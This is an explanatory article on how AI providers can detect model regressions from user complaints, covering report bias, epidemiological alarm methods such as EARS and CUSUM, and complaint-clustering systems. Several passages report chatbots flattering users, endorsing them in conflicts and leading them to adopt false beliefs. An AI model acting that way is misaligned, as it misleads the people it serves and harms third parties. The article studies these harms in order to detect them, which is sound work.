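Engineers could correct for all these distortions by looking at conversations that nobody reported, but privacy rules protect those conversations most, as Willison noted of Anthropic. They can read the reports and see how many are mistaken, but they can't easily find users who were harmed and didn't report it.

Software can do some of the reading instead. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The models then grouped the results into summaries that did not identify anyone. Over 95% of the classifier's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's. A provider could estimate the rate of a particular harm the same way, then compare it with the number of reports to get the report-to-incidence ratio. However, Sharma and colleagues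 could examine only single conversations, so they would have missed harm that built up over several.

Privacy rules also shorten the historical record. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time but rated ones for longer. To study trends over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate.

In that sample, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models were a possible cause, though the rise took several months and a fault in a new model should appear at once. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people discussed could not fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have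 started giving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, which would have given people less reason to rate ordinary failures and left other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not decide between these explanations, even though they had the conversations to classify.

### Harms that produce few complaints

Some regressions may leave the number of user reports unchanged, or even lower it, because users like the result, as they did in OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people, described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those with the sycophantic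 version became more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

Sharma and colleagues found something similar in the ratings of real users. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when users had visibly acted on Claude's advice against their own values, a harm they could recognise and often showed signs of regretting. But it was above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief, which they could not recognise as a harm.

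Providers could therefore treat an unexplained jump in approval after an update as a reason to investigate, though the cause would often be a real improvement.

Other errors are invisible to the user. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be happy with code that is subtly wrong and annoyed by a correct answer that is hard to understand. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that the errors of medical AI also often go unnoticed, and that the US reporting system for medical devices has no regular place for problems such as worse performance on certain groups of patients. Most reports about AI devices concern technical faults, but problems with how people used the devices were four times as likely to harm a patient. A high count can therefore reflect how easy a fault is to notice more than how much harm it does.

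Sometimes an AI model harms someone other than the user. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, some of the harm fell on the friend or relative who never got an apology. That person had not seen the conversation and had no way to report it. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A patient misdiagnosed by a doctor's AI tool is in much the same position, unless the doctor notices and reports the mistake.

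### Comparing voluntary with mandatory reports

Researchers can rarely check voluntary reports against a reliable count. Abraham and colleagues found an exception in self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, relies mainly on news stories. It held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days.

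Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of epidemic phases from public health. They divide the life of an AI harm into six:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the system.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: cases settle at a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but less often and with less severe effects.
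6. Rare, mitigated: controls keep cases infrequent and mild.

They then used the same rules to assign a phase to each of 85 months, once from the news-based incidents and once from the mandatory collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062. Allowing for late reports raised the correlation between the two series only slightly, from 0.12 in the same month to 0.20 with the news-based series two months behind.

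The mandatory data also show why the amount of use matters. The number of incidents in the news-based record stayed almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Readers could not have seen this apparent fall from the count alone, but it was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Human readers did better, at least in hindsight. Abraham and colleagues used the incident reports and their knowledge of the industry to pick out Waymo's first incident in California, the arrival of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the mandatory data. The researchers already knew the history of both companies, so this was not a blind test. They conclude that statistics should inform a panel of experts instead of assigning the phase automatically.

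An AI provider should not expect results this bad from its own user reports, because a thumbs-down arrives within minutes rather than months and a large service gets thousands a day. The incident database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month during the comparison. The study is a better guide to what a regulator could learn from press coverage. Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct for publicity in a second case, deepfakes, by adjusting for the availability of the tools and for worldwide Google searches for the term. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted in March 2022. Nobody can check which date is more accurate, because there are no mandatory reports on deepfakes.

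### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting. Unlike an incident database, it covers one named AI product. People affected by the product describe specific experiences, and an administrator pools the reports over time to learn how the product behaves. Certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. People who don't use the product can also report. For example, patients could report on a tool that writes their doctor's notes, and one of the sample reports concerns a chatbot that keeps telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one".

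The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A provider can fix the product but can also ignore what it finds. An outside body lacks the change log but could still apply pressure through the press or the courts.

Dai and colleagues particularly emphasize pooling reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a response. They know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. American vaccine officials, by contrast, look for side effects that people report more often than expected, and have discovered several that way. Likes and reposts on social media informally pool some reports, but problems that make entertaining posts, as GPT-4o's flattery did, get more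 attention. A dull fault that affects only a few users could go unnoticed for much longer.

Dai and colleagues consider it a serious concern that reports could be too noisy or biased to use. They argue that the extent of the bias depends on how people behave in a real system, which researchers can learn only by running one, and that the concern is a reason to design the system carefully rather than abandon it. An administrator could check a sample of reports, pay for those that prove correct, or use statistical methods that allow for different groups reporting at different rates.

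This reply concedes most of the objection, but the report-to-incidence ratio gives a better answer to part of it. A steady bias cancels out of a comparison. If 99% of harmed users never complain, and that share stays the same, the number of complaints from harmed users still doubles when harm doubles. The comparison fails if the bias changes at the same time as the product, as it may after a widely publicised launch. It also fails if the victims don't know that anything went wrong, because a harm that produces no reports still produces none when it doubles.

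## Expected counts, daily alarm rules and CUSUM

Suppose a provider usually receives about 20 user reports a day in the category "forgets instructions", and today it received 31. Whether that should trigger an alarm depends on how many reports to expect if nothing has changed and how much the daily count normally varies. Epidemiologists estimate both from past counts. Their simplest methods use only the last week or so, and others use several years.

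### A baseline from the past week

Before 2001, most outbreak detectors needed at least five years of past data. After that year's anthrax letters, health departments wanted a detector they could use immediately. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, can start with about a week of counts. Its three main algorithms are called C1, C2 and C3. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) gives their other names as "mild", "medium" and "ultra", in order of sensitivity.

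C1 compares today's count with the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of those 7 days

The standard deviation measures how far a typical day falls from the mean. C1 raises an alarm when the result exceeds 3.

C2 uses the same formula and the same limit, but its seven-day window ends three days before today, so it ignores the two most recent days. C3 adds up the C2 values for today and the two days before, after subtracting 1 from each and counting any negative result as zero:

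C3 = sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over the last three days

C3 raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2. C2 values of 2.2 and 2.1 on successive days would therefore trigger C3, though neither would trigger C2.

The C stands for CUSUM, but Noufaily and colleagues point out that most of these algorithms are Shewhart charts. A Shewhart chart, an older tool from factory quality control, compares each new value with a limit, regardless of the values before it.

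C1 estimates the standard deviation from only seven daily counts, so its alarm threshold can vary by several reports from week to week. Suppose the last seven counts were 18, 22, 25, 17, 20, 23 and 15. Their mean is 20 and their standard deviation is 3.6, so C1 raises an alarm at 31 reports. If the counts had been 18, 27, 14, 22, 25, 13 and 21, the mean would still be 20, but the standard deviation would be 5.3 and the threshold 36. Both weeks are ordinary for a category that averages 20 reports a day.

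This instability also makes false alarms more common than expected from a limit of three standard deviations. If counts followed a bell curve and the true mean and standard deviation were known, about one quiet day in 740 would exceed the limit. When both are estimated from seven days of counts, about one in 65 does. In Hutwagner and colleagues' simulated data, which also had weekday patterns and extra noise, C1 and C2 raised alarms on 2.8% of days in series without outbreaks, or about one day in 36.

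### How a slow regression contaminates its baseline

A moving window takes its baseline from the recent past, so it adapts automatically to seasons and growth, but it also adapts to regressions.

Suppose users file 21, 19, 18, 22, 25, 17, 20, 23 and 15 reports on nine ordinary days. Then a regression begins and affects slightly more people each day, so reports rise by three a day, from 23 on the first day to 44 on the eighth.

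| Day of regression | Reports | C1 (alarm above 3) | C2 (alarm above 3) | C3 (alarm above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 35 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 38 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 41 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 44 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 |

C1 never raises an alarm, even though reports more than double. Each day of the regression enters the window the next morning and raises both the mean and the standard deviation. Once a steady rise covers the whole window, the C1 statistic settles at about 1.85, however steep the rise is.

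This is why C2 leaves a two-day gap. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, call the gap a guard band, which keeps the start of a slow increase out of the baseline. In the example, C2 raises an alarm on day 4. But the gap only delays contamination of the baseline, and by day 8 C2 has fallen below its limit while reports are still climbing. C3 does best here, staying above its limit for as long as the rise continues.

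If reports then level off at 44 a day, all three algorithms soon stop raising alarms, because their baselines have risen to 44. A provider that relied on them would have only a week or two to detect a regression. The Claude routing error of August 2025 held steady for about three weeks before it spread, so any small rise it caused in complaints would have become part of the baseline long before Anthropic began to investigate.

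### Repairs to the short baseline

Weekday patterns can also make C1 miss increases on weekends. Suppose people use an AI model mostly at work, and a category gets 24 reports on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day. The seven-day mean is 20, and the standard deviation is about 7, nearly all of it due to the weekend drop. C1 would then raise an alarm at about 41 reports, so Saturday's reports would have to quadruple to trigger it.

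Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, found an even stronger pattern at American military clinics, where each weekday brought 16–21% of the week's visits and each weekend day only 3–4%. They tested four changes to C2:

- They compared weekdays only with earlier weekdays, and weekend days with earlier weekend days.
- They lengthened the window from 7 days to 14 or 28.
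- They set the standard deviation to at least 1. With a minimum of 0.2, one report in a category that normally gets none is five standard deviations above the mean.
- They adjusted the expected count for the total number of visits that day.

The last change is the most useful for an AI provider. It sets the expected count to today's number of conversations multiplied by the share of past conversations that led to a report in this category. If users filed 560 reports from 28 million conversations over the past 28 days, the expected count for a day with 1.3 million conversations is 26, rather than the daily average of 20.

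The best combination roughly doubled the share of artificial one-day surges that C2 detected in the clinic data, at the same number of alarms. Separating weekdays from weekends slightly reduced detection in data from hospital emergency departments. These departments are about as busy on Sundays as on Tuesdays, so the separation had no pattern to remove, and it forced the algorithm to use older days. A provider should therefore check each product for a weekday pattern before correcting for one. A coding tool probably has one, but a companion chatbot may have a different one or none.

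Short baselines are still useful when older data are misleading. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* used C1 and C2 in Brazil, with windows of 8 and 12 weeks, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the longer record. A major model release may similarly disrupt a provider's record of complaints.

### Baselines from regression models

With several years of data, epidemiologists can estimate the effect of each weekday, season and holiday separately. They do this with a regression model, a statistical method that has nothing to do with regressions in an AI model's behaviour. The one that Jackson and colleagues tested on Seattle's emergency departments uses three years of counts:

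expected count = constant + weekday effect + month effect + holiday effect + trend × time

The detector then calculates the probability of a count at least as high as today's, assuming the expected count is correct, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold.

The English health service uses two more elaborate versions. Farrington Flexible, originally for weekly laboratory reports, models the logarithm of the expected count, μ:

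log μ = constant + trend × time + seasonal effect

Because the effects add on a logarithmic scale, they multiply the count itself. A season that raises reports by 20% therefore adds 4 to a count of 20 and 40 to a count of 200. The model usually uses five years of data and divides the year into ten seasonal periods. It calculates an upper limit, U, that ordinary counts should rarely exceed, and scores the current count, y:

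exceedance score = (y − μ) ÷ (U − μ)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. For example, if the expected count is 20 and the upper limit is 34, a count of 30 scores 0.71 and a count of 36 scores 1.14. Analysts can compare scores across categories of very different sizes.

Farrington Flexible also reduces the effect of contamination by fitting the model twice. The second fit gives less weight to past weeks whose counts were far above the first fit's estimate. A provider could treat unrecognised regressions in its own history the same way. This works best on short, sharp peaks, because a mild regression that lasted for months would look like part of the normal baseline.

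English officials apply RAMMIE (short for "rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis") to their thousands of daily series. It estimates the effects of weekdays, months and public holidays, and can do so for local, regional and national counts together. It also adjusts for changes in the volume of data. According to *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, the adjustment uses either the number of registered patients or the day's total activity, depending on the source.

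*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* describes two kinds of RAMMIE alarm. A historical alarm means that activity is unusual for the time of year, and a spike alarm means that it has risen recently. *Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data during air pollution* applied the method to hospital visits in London and Paris, with one threshold based on the previous two years and the other on the previous two weeks. Using both suits AI services well because a slow regression can raise the two-week threshold and go undetected, but it doesn't raise the two-year threshold in the same way.

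Two years of stable data are hard to get because an AI provider may replace its main model several times in that period, redesign the feedback button and double its number of users. A few months of data are enough to estimate weekday effects, but not to tell whether reports fell because of a summer lull or a better model. For most categories, the practical choice is probably a baseline of one to three months, adjusted for weekday and number of conversations, plus a fixed reference period from before the last major release to catch slow drift.

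### Overdispersion

A baseline also needs an estimate of ordinary variation. The simplest model is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently, such as calls from strangers to a switchboard. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals its mean, so a category that averages 20 reports a day would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which is called overdispersion. Jackson and colleagues' count of respiratory visits averaged 60 a day with a standard deviation of 16, about twice the Poisson value of 7.7. Some of that variation came from weekday and seasonal patterns, which a regression model can remove. The rest arises because events aren't independent. A cold day sends many people to hospital at once, and an annoyed programmer with a large following can prompt a hundred others to complain.

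Ignoring overdispersion leads to more false alarms than expected. Suppose a provider expects 20 reports a day and raises an alarm at 34 or more. If the counts are Poisson, this rule gives a false alarm about once a year. If the variance is twice the mean, which is modest for these data, it gives one about every 37 days.

The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, in which the mean itself changes at random from day to day. It has an extra number, r, that sets the amount of clumping:

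variance = mean + mean² ÷ r

A small r means a lot of clumping, and a very large r gives the Poisson model again. For a mean of 20 and a variance of 40, r is 20. RAMMIE uses the negative binomial model to predict counts, and Farrington Flexible uses it to set the upper limit.

The contamination problem also affects estimates of r. Watkins and colleagues studied 14 years of daily reports of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne infection, in Western Australia. The mean daily count was 1.53 and the variance was 13.76, nine times as large. When they left out the periods that two epidemiologists had identified as outbreaks, the mean was 0.26 and the variance 0.31, so most of the apparent overdispersion had come from the outbreaks. A provider that estimated ordinary variation from a year containing several regressions would set its thresholds so high that the next regression would look normal.

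### Adding up small excesses

A rule that is applied to each day separately misses evidence that builds up over several days. Four days in a row with 28 reports are much stronger evidence than one, but none of them would reach an alarm limit of 34.

One way to use earlier days is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Each day's smoothed count is a mixture of today's count and yesterday's smoothed count:

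smoothed count = ω × today's count + (1 − ω) × yesterday's smoothed count

Jackson and colleagues tried ω = 0.9, which mostly reflects today, and ω = 0.4, which gives 40% of the weight to today, 24% to yesterday and 14% to the day before. They compared the smoothed value with the mean of a 28-day baseline that also skipped the last two days. Smoothing with ω = 0.4 halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a lasting rise only half as large can reach a limit of three standard deviations. However, it also slows the response to a sudden jump.

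The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a different method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It follows from asking how much each day's count favours one explanation over another. Call the expected count m0 if nothing has changed and m1 if a regression has begun. Under the Poisson model, the probability of x reports when the mean is m is:

e^(−m) × m^x ÷ x!

Dividing the probability under m1 by the probability under m0 gives the likelihood ratio. The x! cancels, which leaves:

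likelihood ratio = (m1 ÷ m0)^x × e^(−(m1 − m0))

A ratio of 3 means that today's count is three times as likely if there is a regression. For independent days, the ratios multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms:

evidence from one day = x × ln(m1 ÷ m0) − (m1 − m0)

Dividing by ln(m1 ÷ m0) turns this into a number of reports. The evidence from one day is then simply x − k, where:

k = (m1 − m0) ÷ ln(m1 ÷ m0)

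The number k always lies between m0 and m1. A count above k is evidence for a regression, and a count below k is evidence against one.

Nobody knows in advance when a regression will start, so the detector should consider every possible starting day and keep the one with the strongest evidence. There is a short cut. If the evidence collected so far is negative, a start tomorrow is a better explanation than any earlier start, and the detector can discard the past and begin again from zero. The whole method is therefore one line:

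S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here S_t is the running sum on day t and x_t is that day's count. CUSUM raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold, h. On quiet days the sum drifts down towards zero, and during a regression it drifts up.

### A worked example

In this example, the baseline is 20 reports a day and the detector is designed to detect a rise to 30. The natural logarithm of 30 ÷ 20 is 0.405, so k is 10 ÷ 0.405, or about 24.7. A threshold of ln(365) ÷ 0.405, or about 14.6, guarantees an average run length of at least 365 days. The next six counts are 22, 19, 31, 28, 35 and 33.

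| Day | Reports | Reports − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −5.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | +6.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 28 | +3.3 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 35 | +10.3 | 20.0 (alarm) |
| 6 | 33 | +8.3 | 28.3 |

The alarm comes on day five. The sum was last at zero on day two, so the best estimate is that the trouble began on day three. An engineer can look up that date in the change log.

In this example, false alarms would be rarer than the guarantee requires. If the counts are Poisson with a mean of 20, the detector would give a false alarm only about once in five years, because the running sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. After a real rise to 30 reports a day, it would take about 3.5 days on average to raise an alarm. A rule that tests each day separately and raises an alarm at 36 or more reports would give a false alarm about every three and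 a half years and take 6.4 days on average to detect the same rise. That rule would not have raised an alarm on any of the six counts here.

CUSUM's advantage disappears when the change is large and sudden. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. CUSUM does best on small, lasting changes. They simulated a shift of one-tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the raw data, and CUSUM detected it after 60 observations. When they lowered the threshold to detect the shift faster, the alarm went off long before the change.

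CUSUM also works with a baseline that changes from day to day, so the provider can use expected counts from a regression model. If the detector is always set to detect a 50% rise, k is 1.23 times that day's expected count, and the threshold stays at 14.6. For example, k would be 29.6 on a weekday with 24 expected reports and 12.3 on a Saturday with 10.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The guarantee about false alarms comes from *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971). In a betting analogy, a gambler bets a new dollar every day, at fair odds, that a regression starts that day. Each bet then grows or shrinks with the likelihood ratio of the counts that follow. The CUSUM alarm goes off on the first day that any bet reaches $365. Because the odds are fair, each bet has at most a 1 in 365 chance of ever reaching that amount. Lorden proved that with this limit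 on each bet, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 365 days.

He also showed how quickly any detector could possibly respond. Let I be the average evidence that one day provides once the regression has begun. For Poisson counts:

I = m1 × ln(m1 ÷ m0) − (m1 − m0)

In the worked example, I is 2.16. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is approximately:

delay = ln(average run length) ÷ I

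*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that a detector must collect a certain amount of evidence before an alarm is justified, and that each observation supplies I of it on average. The paper looks for the point in a text where a language model begins to make things up, so its observations are tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of days. It estimates that each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, more than a day of reports supplies in the example above.

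The delay in the formula is the worst case, in which the regression starts after the counts that leave the running sum at its lowest. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes as close to the limit as any method can when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986) strengthened this result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), he showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any average run length, however short, meaning that no other detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

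The logarithm is the most important part of the formula for a provider because it means that making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10), or 2.3, to the evidence required. In the example, this delays detection by about one day, whether false alarms fall from one a month to one in ten months or from one a year to one in ten years. The next table shows how this extra delay depends on the size of the regression. Each row assumes a baseline of 20 reports a day and a CUSUM set for exactly the rise that occurs.

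| Reports per day after the regression | Evidence per day (I) | Delay with one false alarm a year | Extra delay for one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.10 | 61 days | 24 days |
| 25 | 0.58 | 10 days | 4 days |
| 30 | 2.16 | 2.7 days | 1.1 days |
| 40 | 7.73 | Under 1 day | 0.3 days |

These first-order figures can be somewhat too short. With the threshold of 14.6, for example, detecting a rise to 30 actually takes about 3.5 days on average, not 2.7. For small changes, the evidence grows with roughly the square of the rise, so halving the rise makes detection about four times slower. If a provider cares only about large regressions, it can make false alarms very rare with almost no added delay. For a 10% rise in a category of this size, even the best possible detector takes about two months.

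Moustakides's result also applies only to the worst-case delay, and other definitions of delay favour other methods. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting day, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison in which Shiryaev–Roberts was faster than CUSUM at detecting changes that came long after monitoring began, but slower at detecting early ones. A provider has more to gain from improving its baseline than from choosing between these two methods.

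### When the guarantee fails

Lorden's guarantee holds only if the provider knows the baseline exactly, the model of daily variation is right and the daily counts are independent. With user reports, all three conditions will usually fail.

If the baseline in the worked example is set at 20 but the true mean is 22, the average time between false alarms falls from about five years to about five months. An error of that size is easy to make. With a true mean of 20, the average of seven daily Poisson counts is typically off by about 1.7, and the average of 28 is typically off by about 0.8. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, calls it well known that such detectors are very sensitive to errors in the estimated baseline.

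Mei's paper is about how to detect a change when a range of baselines is acceptable. A provider that wants the fewest false alarms in the worst case can set m0 to the top of the range. If the true baseline could be anywhere from 18 to 22, setting m0 to 22 and leaving m1 at 30 raises k to 25.8 and the threshold to 19.0. On the six counts in the example, the alarm then comes on day six instead of day five. That delay seems reasonable in exchange for a guarantee that holds across the range.

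Overdispersion also makes false alarms more frequent. If the variance is twice the mean, the Poisson CUSUM in the example gives a false alarm about every three months. A negative binomial CUSUM, the kind that Watkins and colleagues used, restores the intended false alarm rate. For r = 20, k hardly changes, at 24.5, but the threshold rises from 14.6 to 32.4. The running sum after day six is 29.1, so there is still no alarm. Each day now provides less than half as much evidence, and the expected delay roughly doubles. A provider can shorten the delay somewhat by removing the causes of clumping, for instance by counting each user once a day or merging complaints that quote the same viral post.

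Dependence between days is harder to deal with, because it produces runs of high days, which CUSUM is designed to detect. If a third of each day's excess carries over to the next day, perhaps because people read yesterday's complaints and add their own, the variance of a long sum of counts doubles. This affects false alarms about as much as the overdispersion above. Xie considers dependence normal for deployed language models, since users adapt to earlier answers, and suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the past. In practice, the provider could forecast today's count partly from yesterday's and add up only the differences between the actual and forecast counts. But this also removes part of the signal from a real regression, because its excess carries over every day.

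The provider must also choose m1, the rise to look for, and a poor choice can hide a regression almost completely. With k at 24.7, the running sum drifts downwards even after a lasting rise from 20 to 24 reports a day, so an alarm would come only by chance. The detector can search over many possible rises at once, an extension Lorden also analysed, but running two or three CUSUMs side by side is simpler. If two detectors each have a guaranteed average run length of two years, the pair has a guaranteed average of at least one year, and the higher thresholds this requires add little delay.

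Since no single formula covers all these failures, epidemiologists tested their thresholds on real counts. Watkins and colleagues replayed the Ross River data and chose the limits that gave about one false alarm every six months or every three years. Tokars and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold at the value it exceeded on 1% of past days. A replay automatically includes the overdispersion, the dependence between days and the errors in the baseline. However, a provider would want several years of counts without regressions to check that false alarms come only once a year, and few AI products have existed unchanged for even one year. The provider could instead pool the records of many similar categories, assuming that their noise is similar.

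## Detecting new kinds of complaint in free text

CUSUM and the other detectors work on daily counts, but most complaints are free text. Before a provider can count complaints about forgotten instructions, it has to decide which messages belong in that category. It also needs a way to notice complaints that fit no existing category.

### From messages to daily counts

Hospital clerks type chief complaints in a few words, often abbreviated. The simplest software sorts them by keyword, so "SOB" (shortness of breath) puts a visit in the respiratory syndrome and "vomiting" puts it in the gastrointestinal one. Keyword lists are quick and easy to check, but they miss any unlisted wording and can count "no fever" as a fever. Aronis and colleagues used software that reads the whole patient care report for 79 findings relevant to flu-like illness. It records nearly all of them as present, absent or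 unknown, so "patient denies sore throat" is recorded as sore throat being absent.

AI users have even more ways to say the same thing. One may write "ignores what I said", another "memory of a goldfish", and a third may repeat the instruction in capitals. A classifier, which learns from labelled examples, can put all three in one category. A language model can often do the same from a written description of the category.

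Much of what people send through a feedback form isn't a complaint about a fault. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a year of feedback, about 50 million messages, from the Chinese messaging app WeChat and five related services. They read 10,000 of the messages and found that 4,450 reported no fault. In those, people asked about transfer limits, requested a yawning emoji or complained about their boss. The researchers then trained a classifier to pick out the fault reports. On a test set in which half the messages were fault reports, it flagged 86% of the fault reports, and 91% of the messages it flagged were fault reports.

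A much larger share of the classifier's flags would be wrong on a service where few messages report faults. The test results imply that it wrongly flags about 8% of messages that don't report a fault. In WeChat's workplace app, it flagged 11% of all feedback. If its error rates were the same there, only about 3.5% of messages reported a fault, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages were false alarms. In the main app, it flagged 67% of feedback, and at the same error rates about 97% of those messages would be real fault reports. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the main app gets fewer idle messages because its users must click through several menus before they can write anything.

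### How wide a category should be

Suppose a regression makes a model forget instructions and brings in 15 extra complaints a day. The table shows how long the best possible detector would take to detect it, calculated with the first-order formula for Poisson counts and allowing one false alarm a year in total.

| How the provider counts | Usual reports per day | Reports after the regression | Average delay |
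|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints together | 2,000 | 2,015 | 105 days |
| "Forgets instructions" | 20 | 35 | 1.3 days |
| Ten subcategories, by exact wording | 2 in each | 3.5 in each | 18 days in any one, about a week for the first alarm |

In the widest category, the extra complaints are only a third of the ordinary daily variation. Overdispersion would make them even harder to detect. The ten subcategories together contain the same evidence as the middle row, but each subcategory's detector receives only a tenth of it.

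Nobody knows in advance how broad a category will best reveal the next regression, so it makes sense to count complaints at several levels. OpenAI sorts feedback this way, according to ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee. A complaint might fall under "response quality", then "relevance", then "style" at the narrowest level. As with running several CUSUMs side by side, the extra detectors add little delay to detection.

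### Complaint monitoring at WeChat and Ant Group

Software companies have monitored complaints like this for years. *iFeedback* (2019) describes a tool that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, used on dozens of services over ten months. The tool tracks how often combinations of words appear, which takes much less computing than a full analysis of the language. About 76% of the problems it reported were real, and it found 93% of the severe ones. A weakness of this method is that complaints with no words in common, such as "can't save my video" and "export fails", may describe the same fault.

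A second tool, DIVER, looks for emerging issues in WeChat's Android and iOS apps. *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that DIVER found 18 in one month. Its precision was 29.4% better than an earlier method's, and its recall (the share of real issues found) was 32.5% better.

The most detailed recent account comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TingIS*, describe a system that handles 300,000 customer messages a day and aims to recognise a fault from as few as three complaints:

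1. A language model rewrites each message as a subject and a problem, such as "order payment failed", and leaves out emotion and personal details.
2. The system assigns the message to a part of the business.
3. Within each part, it groups similar summaries. A language model checks whether each group describes a single problem and splits it if not.
4. It compares each group with known events and gives older events less weight, so that last month's fault does not absorb today's complaints. A language model makes the final decision to merge or to open a new event.
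5. It raises an alarm if the number of complaints about an event passes a fixed threshold and is also more than two standard deviations above that event's usual level.

In a month of live use, the system found 95% of high-priority incidents, and 90% of its alarms came within 3.5 minutes of the first complaint. That figure excludes any time between the start of the fault and the first complaint. Customers also know at once when a payment fails, whereas a programmer might need days to suspect that a model has become slightly worse at coding.

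The system merges duplicate complaints but keeps counting them, because deleting them would hide a rise in complaints. On a labelled test set, it had a 21.5% rate of mismerging (putting unrelated problems together) and a 5.8% rate of fragmentation (splitting one problem into several). A standard clustering method had a mismerging rate of 64.3%. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that first separates complaints by business area, their system's mismerging rate rose to 55.2%. An AI provider should probably separate complaints by product too, since "it keeps stopping" may mean different things in a coding tool and in voice mode.

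Wang and colleagues consider mismerging the worse error because it leads engineers to investigate the wrong cause, whereas fragmentation only creates duplicate work. But fragmentation also makes early warning harder, because it divides a rise in complaints among several counts, as in the last row of the table above.

Any system that relies on the volume of reports will miss some serious faults. Jiang and colleagues examined 509 confirmed WeChat issues that users had reported. More severe issues usually drew more feedback, but one issue at the second-highest of five severity levels drew only 15 messages, and one at the lowest level drew about 10,500. Angry or long messages were not reliably more likely to describe severe faults. A user's history was slightly more informative. Of 80 people who had sent several messages, including one about an apparently severe issue, nine had also reported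 another severe issue that year.

### When the classifier changes

A provider can create a false rise in complaints by improving its classifier. Suppose users send 2,000 reports a day, and 20 of them are about forgotten instructions. The old classifier finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, for a total of 20. The new one finds 90% and wrongly flags 0.5%, for a total of 28. The count rises by 40%, although users are sending the same complaints.

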